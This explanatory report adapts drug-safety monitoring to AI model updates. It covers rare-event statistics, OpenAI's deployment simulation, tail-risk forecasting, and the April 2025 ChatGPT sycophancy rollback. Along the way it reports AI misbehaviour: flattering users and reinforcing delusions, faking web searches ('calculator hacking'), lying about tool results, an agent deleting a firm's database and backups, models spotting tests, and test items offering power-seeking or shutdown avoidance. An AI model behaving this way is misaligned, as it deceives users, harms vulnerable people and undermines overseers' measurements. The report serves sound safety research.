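# Detecting rare, severe harms after AI model updates: what drug safety monitoring can teach

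## What can a model update change, and which harms are at issue?

Drug safety monitoring, or pharmacovigilance, looks for harms from a medicine after it goes on sale, because the trials before approval are too small to show rare effects. Companies that run large AI models have much the same problem. Several times a year they change the behaviour of systems that hundreds of millions of people use, and a change that looks good in testing can still seriously harm a very small share of those people. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 900 million people use OpenAI's ChatGPT each week, so a harm that affects one in a million weekly users affects 900 people.

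### How a deployed model changes

A model update is any change to a deployed AI system that alters its behaviour. The most familiar kind is new training, which OpenAI described in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) after withdrawing an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. Engineers start with a pre-trained model, which has learned to predict text from an enormous body of writing, and fine-tune it on examples of good responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to prompts, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together are called post-training. OpenAI gave GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model,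 five major updates of this kind in about a year, often merging many small adjustments that it had tested separately.

A lab can also change a model's behaviour without retraining it. It can edit the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message. It can change the model's memory, which brings in material from a user's earlier conversations, or its tools, which let it search the web, run code or operate other software. It can also change the safeguards outside the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes routing sensitive conversations to safer models and adding reminders to take breaks during long sessions.

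Changes that involve no new training can matter as much as training does. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of which involved new training. On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering. On March 26, it shipped a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. On April 16, it added a line to the system prompt that capped most final responses at 100 words. That line had passed several weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Because each change affected a different group of users on a different schedule, the combined effect looked like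 a vague general decline, and Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. The harm in this case was bad code, which is mild and fairly common, and a rare harm would have been harder to trace.

Before release, an update usually passes through several checks. Offline evaluations run the new version on fixed sets of test prompts. Expert testers talk to it and form an impression. Safety evaluations test for dangerous answers and can block a launch. The lab then runs an A/B test, a randomised comparison in which some users get the new version and others the old. At OpenAI in 2025, the A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If the results are good, the lab may begin a staged rollout, releasing the update to a growing share of users. It may also keep a holdback group, users whom it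 randomly leaves on the old version so that it can compare the two versions over the same days. If something goes wrong, it can order a rollback, which returns users to an earlier version.

Labs do not always take every step. After the Claude Code episode, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods" for any change that might reduce the model's intelligence. During a soak period, a change runs for a while before it spreads further.

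These checks are mostly good at measuring common behaviours. An A/B test can show that users prefer the new version slightly more often, but a catastrophe in a few conversations per million barely changes the average rating. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a newer check, deployment simulation, in which engineers replay past conversations through an unreleased model to estimate how often it will misbehave. Even deployment simulation cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

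### What counts as a rare severe harm

Drug regulators have working definitions of "rare" and "severe". In European product information, a "rare" side effect is one that affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 patients, and a "very rare" one affects fewer than 1 in 10,000 (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024, *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*). Regulators treat an event as serious if it kills or threatens life, puts someone in hospital, leaves lasting disability or causes a birth defect. For AI models, it makes sense to add irreversible losses of similar gravity, such as the destruction of a company's records. A rare, severe harm is then one of that gravity that affects fewer than 1 in 1,000 users, and often far fewer. Three quite different kinds of harm fit this description.

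One possible harm to individual users is that a conversation contributes to a suicide or a psychotic episode. Morrin and colleagues analysed 185 accounts of mental harm that people had sent to a support group, the Human Line Project. Raters found delusional beliefs in 102 of the accounts, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly endorsed the beliefs. Four accounts described a death by suicide. Morrin and colleagues note that the sample is self-selected and the accounts are unverified, so it cannot show how common these harms are or what caused them.

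Existing rates measure distress among chatbot users, not harm caused by the model. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. With 900 million weekly users, those shares would come to about 630,000 and 1.35 million people. Most of them would presumably have been in distress without the chatbot. The harm at issue is whatever the model adds, or fails to prevent when a better version would have.

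**Harmful actions by agents.** An agent is a model that acts through tools, so it can do damage without persuading anyone. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes how an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wiped the data of a small firm that makes software for car rental businesses, causing a 30-hour outage. The agent needed only one command, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, and the firm's cloud provider allowed that command to delete the backups too. The model's behaviour and the permissions around it both contributed to the damage. An update can raise the risk through either, by making the model more likely to run destructive commands or by giving it a more powerful tool.

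One harm at issue is **a single event with mass casualties**, such as an attack with a biological weapon built with a model's help. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers harms on this scale. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports the framework's threshold as more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident.

Drug safety methods apply mainly to harms that recur. Suicides and deleted databases happen one at a time, so a lab that notices an increase early can prevent later cases. Counting does not work for a mass-casualty event, because the first one is already the disaster. A count of zero is not very reassuring either. If an update doubled the yearly chance of such an event from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the probability of a year without one would fall only from 99.9% to 99.8%, so a quiet year would be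 almost worthless as evidence about the update. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that historical data are sparse or absent for risks of low probability and high severity, and that analysts may have to fall back on structured expert judgement, whose limits in this field have not been well explored. A lab can count precursors, which are more common and less harmful events that may warn of a rare severe one, such as attempts to get weapons instructions out of a model. Otherwise it depends on tests and safeguards that are in place before release.

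### What drug safety monitoring does

Studies of a new drug before approval generally have no more than 3,000 participants, as Balendran and colleagues note. If a side effect affects 1 patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people will have 0.3 cases on average, and about three in four such trials will have none. Trial participants are also less often very young or very old than later patients, and they have fewer other illnesses and take fewer other drugs. A larger trial would be more likely to detect rare side effects, but it would cost more and keep a useful drug from patients for longer. Regulators therefore approve drugs with incomplete knowledge of their effects and continue to monitor them after approval.

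Modern drug safety monitoring goes back to thalidomide, a sedative that a West German company began to sell in 1957 and that many women took for nausea in early pregnancy. It caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 babies before two doctors, Widukind Lenz in Hamburg and William McBride in Sydney, warned about it in 1961. Within a few years, several governments had set up national schemes, including Britain's Yellow Card, through which doctors could report suspected harms from any drug.

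Most of the vocabulary of drug safety monitoring also applies to AI. An adverse event is a harm that follows use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. A stroke in a patient who began a new pill last week is an adverse event even if the stroke would have happened anyway. The background rate is how often the harm would occur without the product or the change under study. Exposure is the amount of use over which we count harms, measured in patients or years of treatment for a drug and in users or conversations for a model. Without knowing the exposure, we can't tell whether 50 strokes is a high rate or a low one.

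Harms come to light in two ways. A spontaneous report is an unsolicited report of a suspected harm from a patient, doctor, relative or other witness. Active surveillance is a systematic search for harms in records. Either can produce a signal, which is information that suggests a new or changed link between a product and a harm. A signal is strong enough to investigate but is not proof. Much of the skill in drug safety lies in investigating signals and deciding when to act on them, because people get hurt while a regulator waits for certainty, but acting on every signal would take good drugs away from people who need them.

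### Earlier proposals to do this for AI

The idea of applying these methods to AI began in hospitals. Peter Embí, a specialist in medical informatics, is usually credited with coining "algorithmovigilance" in a 2021 paper, but he and three colleagues were already discussing the subject under that name at a policy forum in December 2019 (Regenstrief Institute, *Algorithmovigilance*, 2019). Embí (2024) defines the term as the scientific study and prevention of adverse effects of algorithms in health care, akin to pharmacovigilance for drugs.

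Balendran and colleagues developed the analogy in more detail by considering how five drug safety practices would apply to a medical AI system: evaluation after approval, case reports, standard terminology, assessment of causes, and publication of known side effects. A case report, for instance, would record the software version, the other systems that fed into its decision, and the sequence of events that led to the error. By November 2026, *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* treated the term as established and recommended that hospitals write a monitoring plan before deployment, with alert thresholds and criteria for rollback.

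Most of this work concerns tools that clinicians use on patients. Chatbots that anyone can use at any hour are a different product, and it was not until 2026 that several papers addressed them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) urges AI companies to share anonymised adverse event data with researchers and health authorities, including borderline cases in which no harm followed. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) proposes adapting the Yellow Card scheme to mental harms from AI. Morrin and colleagues, who found no surveillance data, want future studies to relate harms to particular model deployments and updates.

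### Where models differ from drugs

An AI lab has two advantages over any drug company. First, it can look up which version produced each response, whereas a drug maker knows roughly how many boxes it has sold but not who took the pills or when. (Whether the lab should read the conversations is a separate question, since they can be as private as medical records.) Second, a lab can reverse a change quickly. OpenAI needed around 24 hours for a full rollback in April 2025, while a drug maker has to get its product back from pharmacies and patients' homes. But this speed helps only once the lab knows that something is wrong, and the three Claude Code changes stayed in place for 34, 15 and 4 days.

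Other differences make the lab's task harder. A drug stays the same molecule for decades, so evidence about it accumulates, but a model version may last only a few months, and the evidence about it can become outdated before anyone has gathered enough. One person also uses several versions. In the study by Morrin and colleagues, the median length of use, among people for whom it was known, was 12 months, about the period in which GPT-4o went through five major updates. If someone becomes delusional in the eleventh month of use, it is far from clear which version caused it.

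Reports from outside the lab do little to settle the question. The Human Line Project's form for relatives asked which platform the person had used and when the harm happened, but not which version of the model. Relatives would seldom have known the version anyway. Only 86 of the 185 accounts gave a month of onset. Those dates cluster between April and September 2025, and Morrin and colleagues note that in April OpenAI released the update that made ChatGPT more flattering and let ChatGPT draw on a user's past chats. They add that the cluster may merely reflect growing use.

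The most awkward difference from drug monitoring is that the injury usually happens outside the log. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a lawsuit in which a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Whether or not the claim is true, a log may contain someone's last conversation but no record of their death. Where health records are good, a researcher can find the prescription and the later hospital admission in the same patient's file, but no comparable file links a chat history to a hospital admission or a lost job. Agents are a partial exception, since the log includes the command that deletes a database.

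Drug makers are required by law to file periodic safety reports after approval, whereas Ziosi and colleagues describe current monitoring of the most advanced AI systems as largely voluntary and fragmented.

### A running example

Suppose a lab handles 100 million conversations a day and replaces version A of its model with version B. A certain severe harm occurs in 1 conversation in a million under A and 2 in a million under B. Once everyone is on B, the expected number of harms rises from 100 a day to 200, so about 100 additional people are injured for each day the lab delays a rollback. Over a year, that would be 36,500 people.

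The same doubling is very hard to detect early in a rollout. If B gets 1% of the traffic, it handles a million conversations a day, and the lab should expect two harms a day instead of the one A would have produced. Counts this small often vary by one or more through chance alone. The lab's count will also be incomplete, because no lab learns of every harm.

The one-in-a-million risk is per conversation, so it can't be compared directly with the risks in a drug leaflet, which are per person. Someone who has two conversations a day has 730 in a year. If every conversation carried the same risk, that person's yearly chance of harm would be about 7 in 10,000 under A and 15 in 10,000 under B. A drug regulator would class the first as rare and the second as uncommon. But the risk is surely concentrated in a small group of vulnerable people who use the product heavily, and their yearly chance of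 harm would be much higher.

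## How rare a harm can be ruled out before release?

Suppose the lab in the running example replays 1 million conversations through version B before release and finds no case of the severe harm. B could still cause the harm at a rate low enough for the test to miss.

Let p be the chance of the harm in one conversation. The chance that n conversations all pass without a case is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, we rule out any p that would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time. The highest p that survives is the one for which

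(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p, the 95% upper bound on the rate when no cases turn up in n trials, is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a death has shown only that the death rate is probably below 1 in 100.

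For the lab's clean test of 1 million conversations, the bound is 3 in a million. At 100 million conversations a day, that still allows up to 300 cases a day, more than B causes. B would pass this test with no cases about 14% of the time. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in the test, but after release it would happen 10 times a day.

A larger test would help, but the lab would have to compare counts rather than look for a count of zero, because version A already causes the harm once in a million conversations. In 10 million replayed conversations, A would produce 10 cases on average and B would produce 20. If the lab blocked the release whenever it found 16 or more cases, it would wrongly block an update no worse than A about 5% of the time and catch B about 84% of the time. This assumes that the lab knows A's rate exactly and recognises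 every case.

The rule of three also assumes that the lab's graders recognize every case. If they miss half, the bound doubles to 6/n. The rule covers only one kind of harm, named in advance. To bound 20 kinds with 95% confidence that all the bounds hold, a lab can split the 5% error equally among them, which gives about 6/n for each kind. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) develops bounds for this situation, where many kinds of event might exist that have not yet appeared in the sample.

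Public safety tests are far smaller than a million conversations. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to them. If a model gives no harmful responses to 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, its rate of harmful responses to such prompts could still be as high as 0.57%. The largest suite in that review had 2,100 prompts, which lowers the bound to 0.14%. A model that responds harmfully to 1 in 1,000 of these prompts would give no harmful responses on AdvBench 59% of the time. The prompts are deliberately hostile, so these percentages don't apply to ordinary conversations. Some published results don't support any bound. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported rate of 0% need not mean zero events if the developer gives neither the number of trials nor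 the rounding rule.

### Tests that someone wrote in advance

A regression set is a fixed collection of prompts that a lab runs on every new version to check that the update has not broken anything. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, recommend testing each update on a regression set and also on a fresh set that reflects how use has shifted. They suggest a simple measure of drift, the share of requests for which the outcome (such as answering, declining or passing the case to a person) differs between the old and new versions. But they note that it misses changes in the content of an answer. For example, if the old version gently questioned a user's delusion and the new one agrees with it, the measure shows no drift because both versions answered.

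Scoring the content would fix that problem, but only for prompts in the regression set. Those prompts come from failures the lab has already seen or imagined, so the set catches only changes that someone thought to test for. OpenAI likewise says that conventional evaluations require "knowing what harms to measure". Its GPT-5.1 model, for example, began using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had done a search. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking" and had no reason to test for it before GPT-5.1. Trying an update on real users doesn't solve the problem by itself either, since the A/B test of ChatGPT's April 2025 update tracked ratings and usage rather than flattery.

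### Replaying real conversations

Deployment simulation tries to get around this by using prompts that nobody had to think of. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described how OpenAI does it:

1. Engineers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after removing account details and other identifying information. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and discard the rest. The part they keep is called the prefix.
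2. The unreleased model writes the next reply to each prefix, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the lab isn't yet tracking.
4. For each kind of misbehaviour, the engineers write a grader, a set of instructions with which another model labels replies. They then freeze the graders and count. The resulting rates are forecasts of how often the new model will misbehave after release.
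5. After release, the team runs the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compares the rates with the forecasts.

The graders have to stay frozen because otherwise a change in measurement could look like a change in the model. The method is valuable because its fifth step turns a safety test into a prediction that can fail.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The 20 categories it tracked covered forbidden content, such as unsafe help with self-harm, and dishonesty, such as lying about the results of a tool. The sample left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attachments and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. These exclusions are sensible for privacy, but people may well choose temporary chats for the conversations most relevant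 to detecting severe harms.

#### How good were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues first tested whether the simulation could predict which misbehaviours would become more common and which less. They compared it with OpenAI's usual method, which runs each model on difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The comparison covered nine categories of forbidden content over three releases, giving 27 cases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the difficult prompts. Over all 27 cases, including the smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

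Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were in one category, extremist content. None of the four models produced an unsafe response to the prompts in that category, but the rate in real conversations went from 0.1 per 100,000 replies to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6. The fixed test missed this large relative increase.

The simplest forecast, that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one, is harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Williams and colleagues explain that many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which favours a forecast of no change. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate in 8. That is encouraging, but a lab can't know before release which categories will change that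 much.

The team registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The published figures use the second set and include later corrections to some errors in the comparison data.

The table gives some of the forecasts from Williams and colleagues, in cases per 100,000 replies.

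| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, and it predicted a large fall when the rate tripled. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real product. They estimate that the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the environment had matched perfectly. Better engineering could probably fix this mismatch. However, the simulation also failed to predict the rise in emotional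 dependence and in the reinforcement of delusions, the two categories closest to the psychological harms at issue here.

OpenAI puts the median error across all the releases at a factor of 1.5. In the running example, the lab is looking for a doubling, so a typical error would be nearly as large as the change itself.

Another advantage of simulation over conventional tests is that models can't easily tell it from real use. A model may behave better when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues had a copy of GPT-5.2 classify GPT-5.2's conversations. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% in every group of conventional tests.

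Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files and websites that may have changed. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could also cause the damage the lab wants to prevent. OpenAI therefore had a second model imitate the tools, and gave it access to the original session, the matching version of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services. A judge model shown one real and one simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the second model lacked that access, the judge made this mistake 11.6% of the time.

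#### How rare a failure can the simulation find?

Williams and colleagues also calculated how rare a new kind of misbehaviour could be before their audit might miss it. They had about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations from after the release, and they assumed that the audit would detect anything that occurred at least 10 times. A behaviour with a true rate of 0.00286% would appear 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. If there were up to 10 new kinds of misbehaviour at that rate, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%. The threshold is therefore about 0.003%, or 1 in 35,000 conversations.

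The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4, but in the running example, a behaviour just below the threshold would occur about 2,900 times a day. The assumption that the audit notices every behaviour that appears more than 10 times is also optimistic. The main evidence for it is that the audit, run in retrospect, would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that behaviour was fairly common.

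Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million, which agrees with the 10% calculated above. They add that old conversations may never trigger a failure that depends on an ability no earlier model had. They recommend other methods for such risks, and OpenAI has kept using them. Its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports results on challenging requests drawn from production and on attacks by human testers.

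The simulation can also miss harms that build up slowly, because it regenerates only one reply and everything before that reply comes from the old model. If the new model would lead a user into a delusion over several weeks, the prefixes contain none of that influence. Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates, but those were preliminary experiments on their 20 categories, and months of use involve far more than a few extra turns.

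#### Can outsiders do the same?

Only the lab has its users' conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested WildChat as a substitute. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose participants agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. Sheahan and Carroll had recent OpenAI models write new final replies for about 100,000 of the conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates in real use.

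Forecasts from WildChat were more accurate than one might expect from such old data. In the main study by Williams and colleagues, they were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent conversations. They also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time. But for the categories most relevant to agents, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat is also a poor source for harms that develop over long conversations, because two-thirds of its conversations had no more than two user messages.

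WildChat is also too small to detect rare harms reliably. Sheahan and Carroll note that with 100,000 conversations, a behaviour needs a rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing even once, which follows from the rule of three. Outside evaluators can use WildChat as an independent check on common failures, but they can't use it to rule out a harm that occurs in one conversation in a million.

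### Extrapolating from small tests

If a lab can't run a big enough test, it may be able to extrapolate from a small one, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A model can respond to the same query in many ways, so a query that produced a safe answer once might produce a dangerous one once in ten thousand tries. They call the chance of a dangerous answer the query's elicitation probability. A test that samples one answer per query shows only whether that answer was safe. Elicitation probabilities show how likely each query is to produce a dangerous answer, and the highest ones contain information about worse queries that the test didn't include.

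The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other rare extremes, allows three limiting shapes for the top end of a distribution. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel shape, for which the logarithm of S is nearly a straight line among the highest scores:

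log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.

Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. By definition S(Q(n)) = 1/n, so −log n = aQ(n) + b, and therefore

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

The lab fits a and b to the ten highest scores in its test, calculates Q for the number of queries it expects after release, and converts Q back into a probability with p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

As an invented example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1 in 100 have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 reaches 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line stays straight, the exponent shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten, to about 2.7 for the riskiest 1 in 10,000, 1.8 for 1 in 100,000 and 1.2 for 1 in a million. The riskiest query in a million would then produce a harmful answer about 6.5% of the time, although the lab would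 probably have seen no harmful answers in its test.

Jones and colleagues first tried this on misuse. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they had a model write 100,000 queries meant to extract instructions. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and the base versions of both. To save computation, they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all of the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude; the Gumbel method fits a line to only the top ten. Underestimates are the dangerous kind of error here because they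 make a bad update look safe, and the simpler method underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

In a forecast closer to the running example, Jones and colleagues estimated the chance that at least one harmful answer would appear if each query got a single response. Their forecasts from 1,000 test queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the bell curve. They found that this total risk can be high even when no single query is especially dangerous, because many tiny probabilities add up.

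Jones and colleagues also tested behaviour that no user had asked for. They wrote 100,000 system prompts for ordinary assistants, in fields such as sales and medicine, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was for the model to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. The advantage was smaller in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the small test had made the bad choice more likely than not. There the error was 0.14, compared with 0.18. They acknowledge that multiple-choice answers may be weak evidence of what a model would do in a real task.

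The method assumes that the line stays straight all the way to deployment scale and that the test includes the kinds of query that will turn out worst (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*). If a rare kind of query is present in deployment but missing from the test, the line describes only the other queries, and the forecast may be far too low. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real WildChat prompts labelled "toxic", and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

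They propose fine-tuning the model until its worst failures fall closer to the line, rather than changing the forecast. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared error by factors of 14 and about 60. On the toxic prompts, training designed to change the model as little as possible reduced it by a factor of 3.2. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so it isn't clear whether a lab could do this with a flagship model.

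The lab in the running example might also need to extrapolate beyond the range that Jones and colleagues tested, which was at most three orders of magnitude. Going from 1 million test conversations to a day's traffic takes two orders of magnitude, but going to a year's traffic takes more than four. Another limitation is that the method forecasts what the model will write, not who will get hurt. It could help estimate the chance that an agent issues a destructive command, but it is much less suitable for a suicide after months of conversation, because no single reply has a measurable probability of causing it.

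### Looking harder where the risk is

Instead of extrapolating, a lab can spend more of its test on the conversations most likely to go wrong. Williams and colleagues suggest this as a future improvement to deployment simulation. The technique is called stratified sampling. The lab divides conversations into groups, or strata, by apparent risk, and samples the risky ones much more heavily than their share of traffic. It then corrects for this by weighting each group's failure rate by the group's true share:

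overall rate = (share of group 1 × rate in group 1) + (share of group 2 × rate in group 2) + ...

Suppose that a classifier flags 0.1% of the lab's conversations as high-risk, and that these contain 90% of the severe harms. If the lab replays 100,000 flagged conversations through B, it should then find about 180 harms, where A would have produced about 90. That difference is too large to attribute to chance. A random sample of the same size would probably contain no severe harms. The lab can also adjust its sampling as results come in. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) includes a method that keeps sending more samples to the groups where failures look most frequent and the estimates are least certain.

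A lab can apply the same idea to the model's replies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make an unsafe copy of a model by altering its internal activity, and sample replies from the copy, which misbehaves far more often. They then multiply each harmful reply by a weight:

weight = probability of the reply under the real model ÷ probability under the unsafe copy.

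Averaging these weights over all the sampled replies, with harmless replies counted as zero, gives an unbiased estimate of how often the real model would misbehave. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing. They also found that harmless-looking rewording of a query could change the risk by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to the risk for another. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid the need for a second model by sampling from the original one and repeatedly shifting sampling effort towards unfinished replies that seem likely to end in a failure.

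Schwarzer and Niekum object to all such methods on practical grounds, because deliberately producing many severe failures can itself be dangerous. This presumably matters more for an agent with real tools than for a chatbot whose replies nobody will read.

The statistical objection is more fundamental, because reweighting can only correct for failures that the sample contains. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that a sample of practical size can miss failures that the real model produces but the amplified model rarely does. The estimate also becomes very noisy when a few failures receive most of the weight.

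Stratified sampling has the same weakness in the conversations that the classifier doesn't flag. Suppose the lab replays 100,000 flagged conversations and 900,000 unflagged ones, and finds nothing in the unflagged group. By the rule of three, the rate there could still be as high as 1 in 300,000, which allows about 330 cases a day among 99.9 million unflagged conversations. The lab measures the danger it knew about well, but if an update creates a new danger in unflagged conversations, the upper bound is slightly worse than the 300 cases a day from a purely random sample of the same size.

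## What happened when ChatGPT was updated in April 2025?

A larger test does not help if nobody measures the behaviour that changes. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model conspicuously sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of the truth. The failure was common enough that users noticed it almost at once, yet the update had passed OpenAI's checks. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the episode for the New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, using interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Their account and OpenAI's own post-mortem make this the best-documented rollback of an AI model.

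### Warnings in March

In March 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other company leaders received a wave of puzzling emails. The writers felt that ChatGPT understood them better than any human did, and some believed it was revealing cosmic secrets to them. Altman passed the emails on to several colleagues to investigate. In drug safety terms, the emails were something like spontaneous reports, except that the writers thought the conversations were incredible and weren't complaining about them.

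The same month, OpenAI and researchers at MIT published a study of how ChatGPT affected its users' emotional well-being. They had surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people recruited to use it daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, since lonely or distressed people may talk to a chatbot more. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the safety researchers suggested nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the company didn't act on the suggestion for months.

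OpenAI also had an investigations team, but it looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so it had no good way to tell whether the emails came from a few unusual people or reflected thousands of similar conversations.

### From release to rollback

Meanwhile, engineers were preparing the next update to GPT-4o. They made many candidate versions and ran A/B tests on the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations. A version that came to be called HH performed best. Users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily, which by then was an important measure of success at the company.

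Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then gave HH what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". The team said that HH felt off because it pushed too hard to keep the conversation going and validated users with over-the-top language. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI is vaguer in its post-mortem, where it writes that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, though some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off. On either account, OpenAI gave the good numbers more weight than the team's unease.

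OpenAI began rolling out the update on April 24 and finished the next day. Its *Model Release Notes* described "subtle changes" that made the model "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". Users complained right away. A programmer's blog (Willison, 2025) reproduces an exchange in which the model called a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick "genius".

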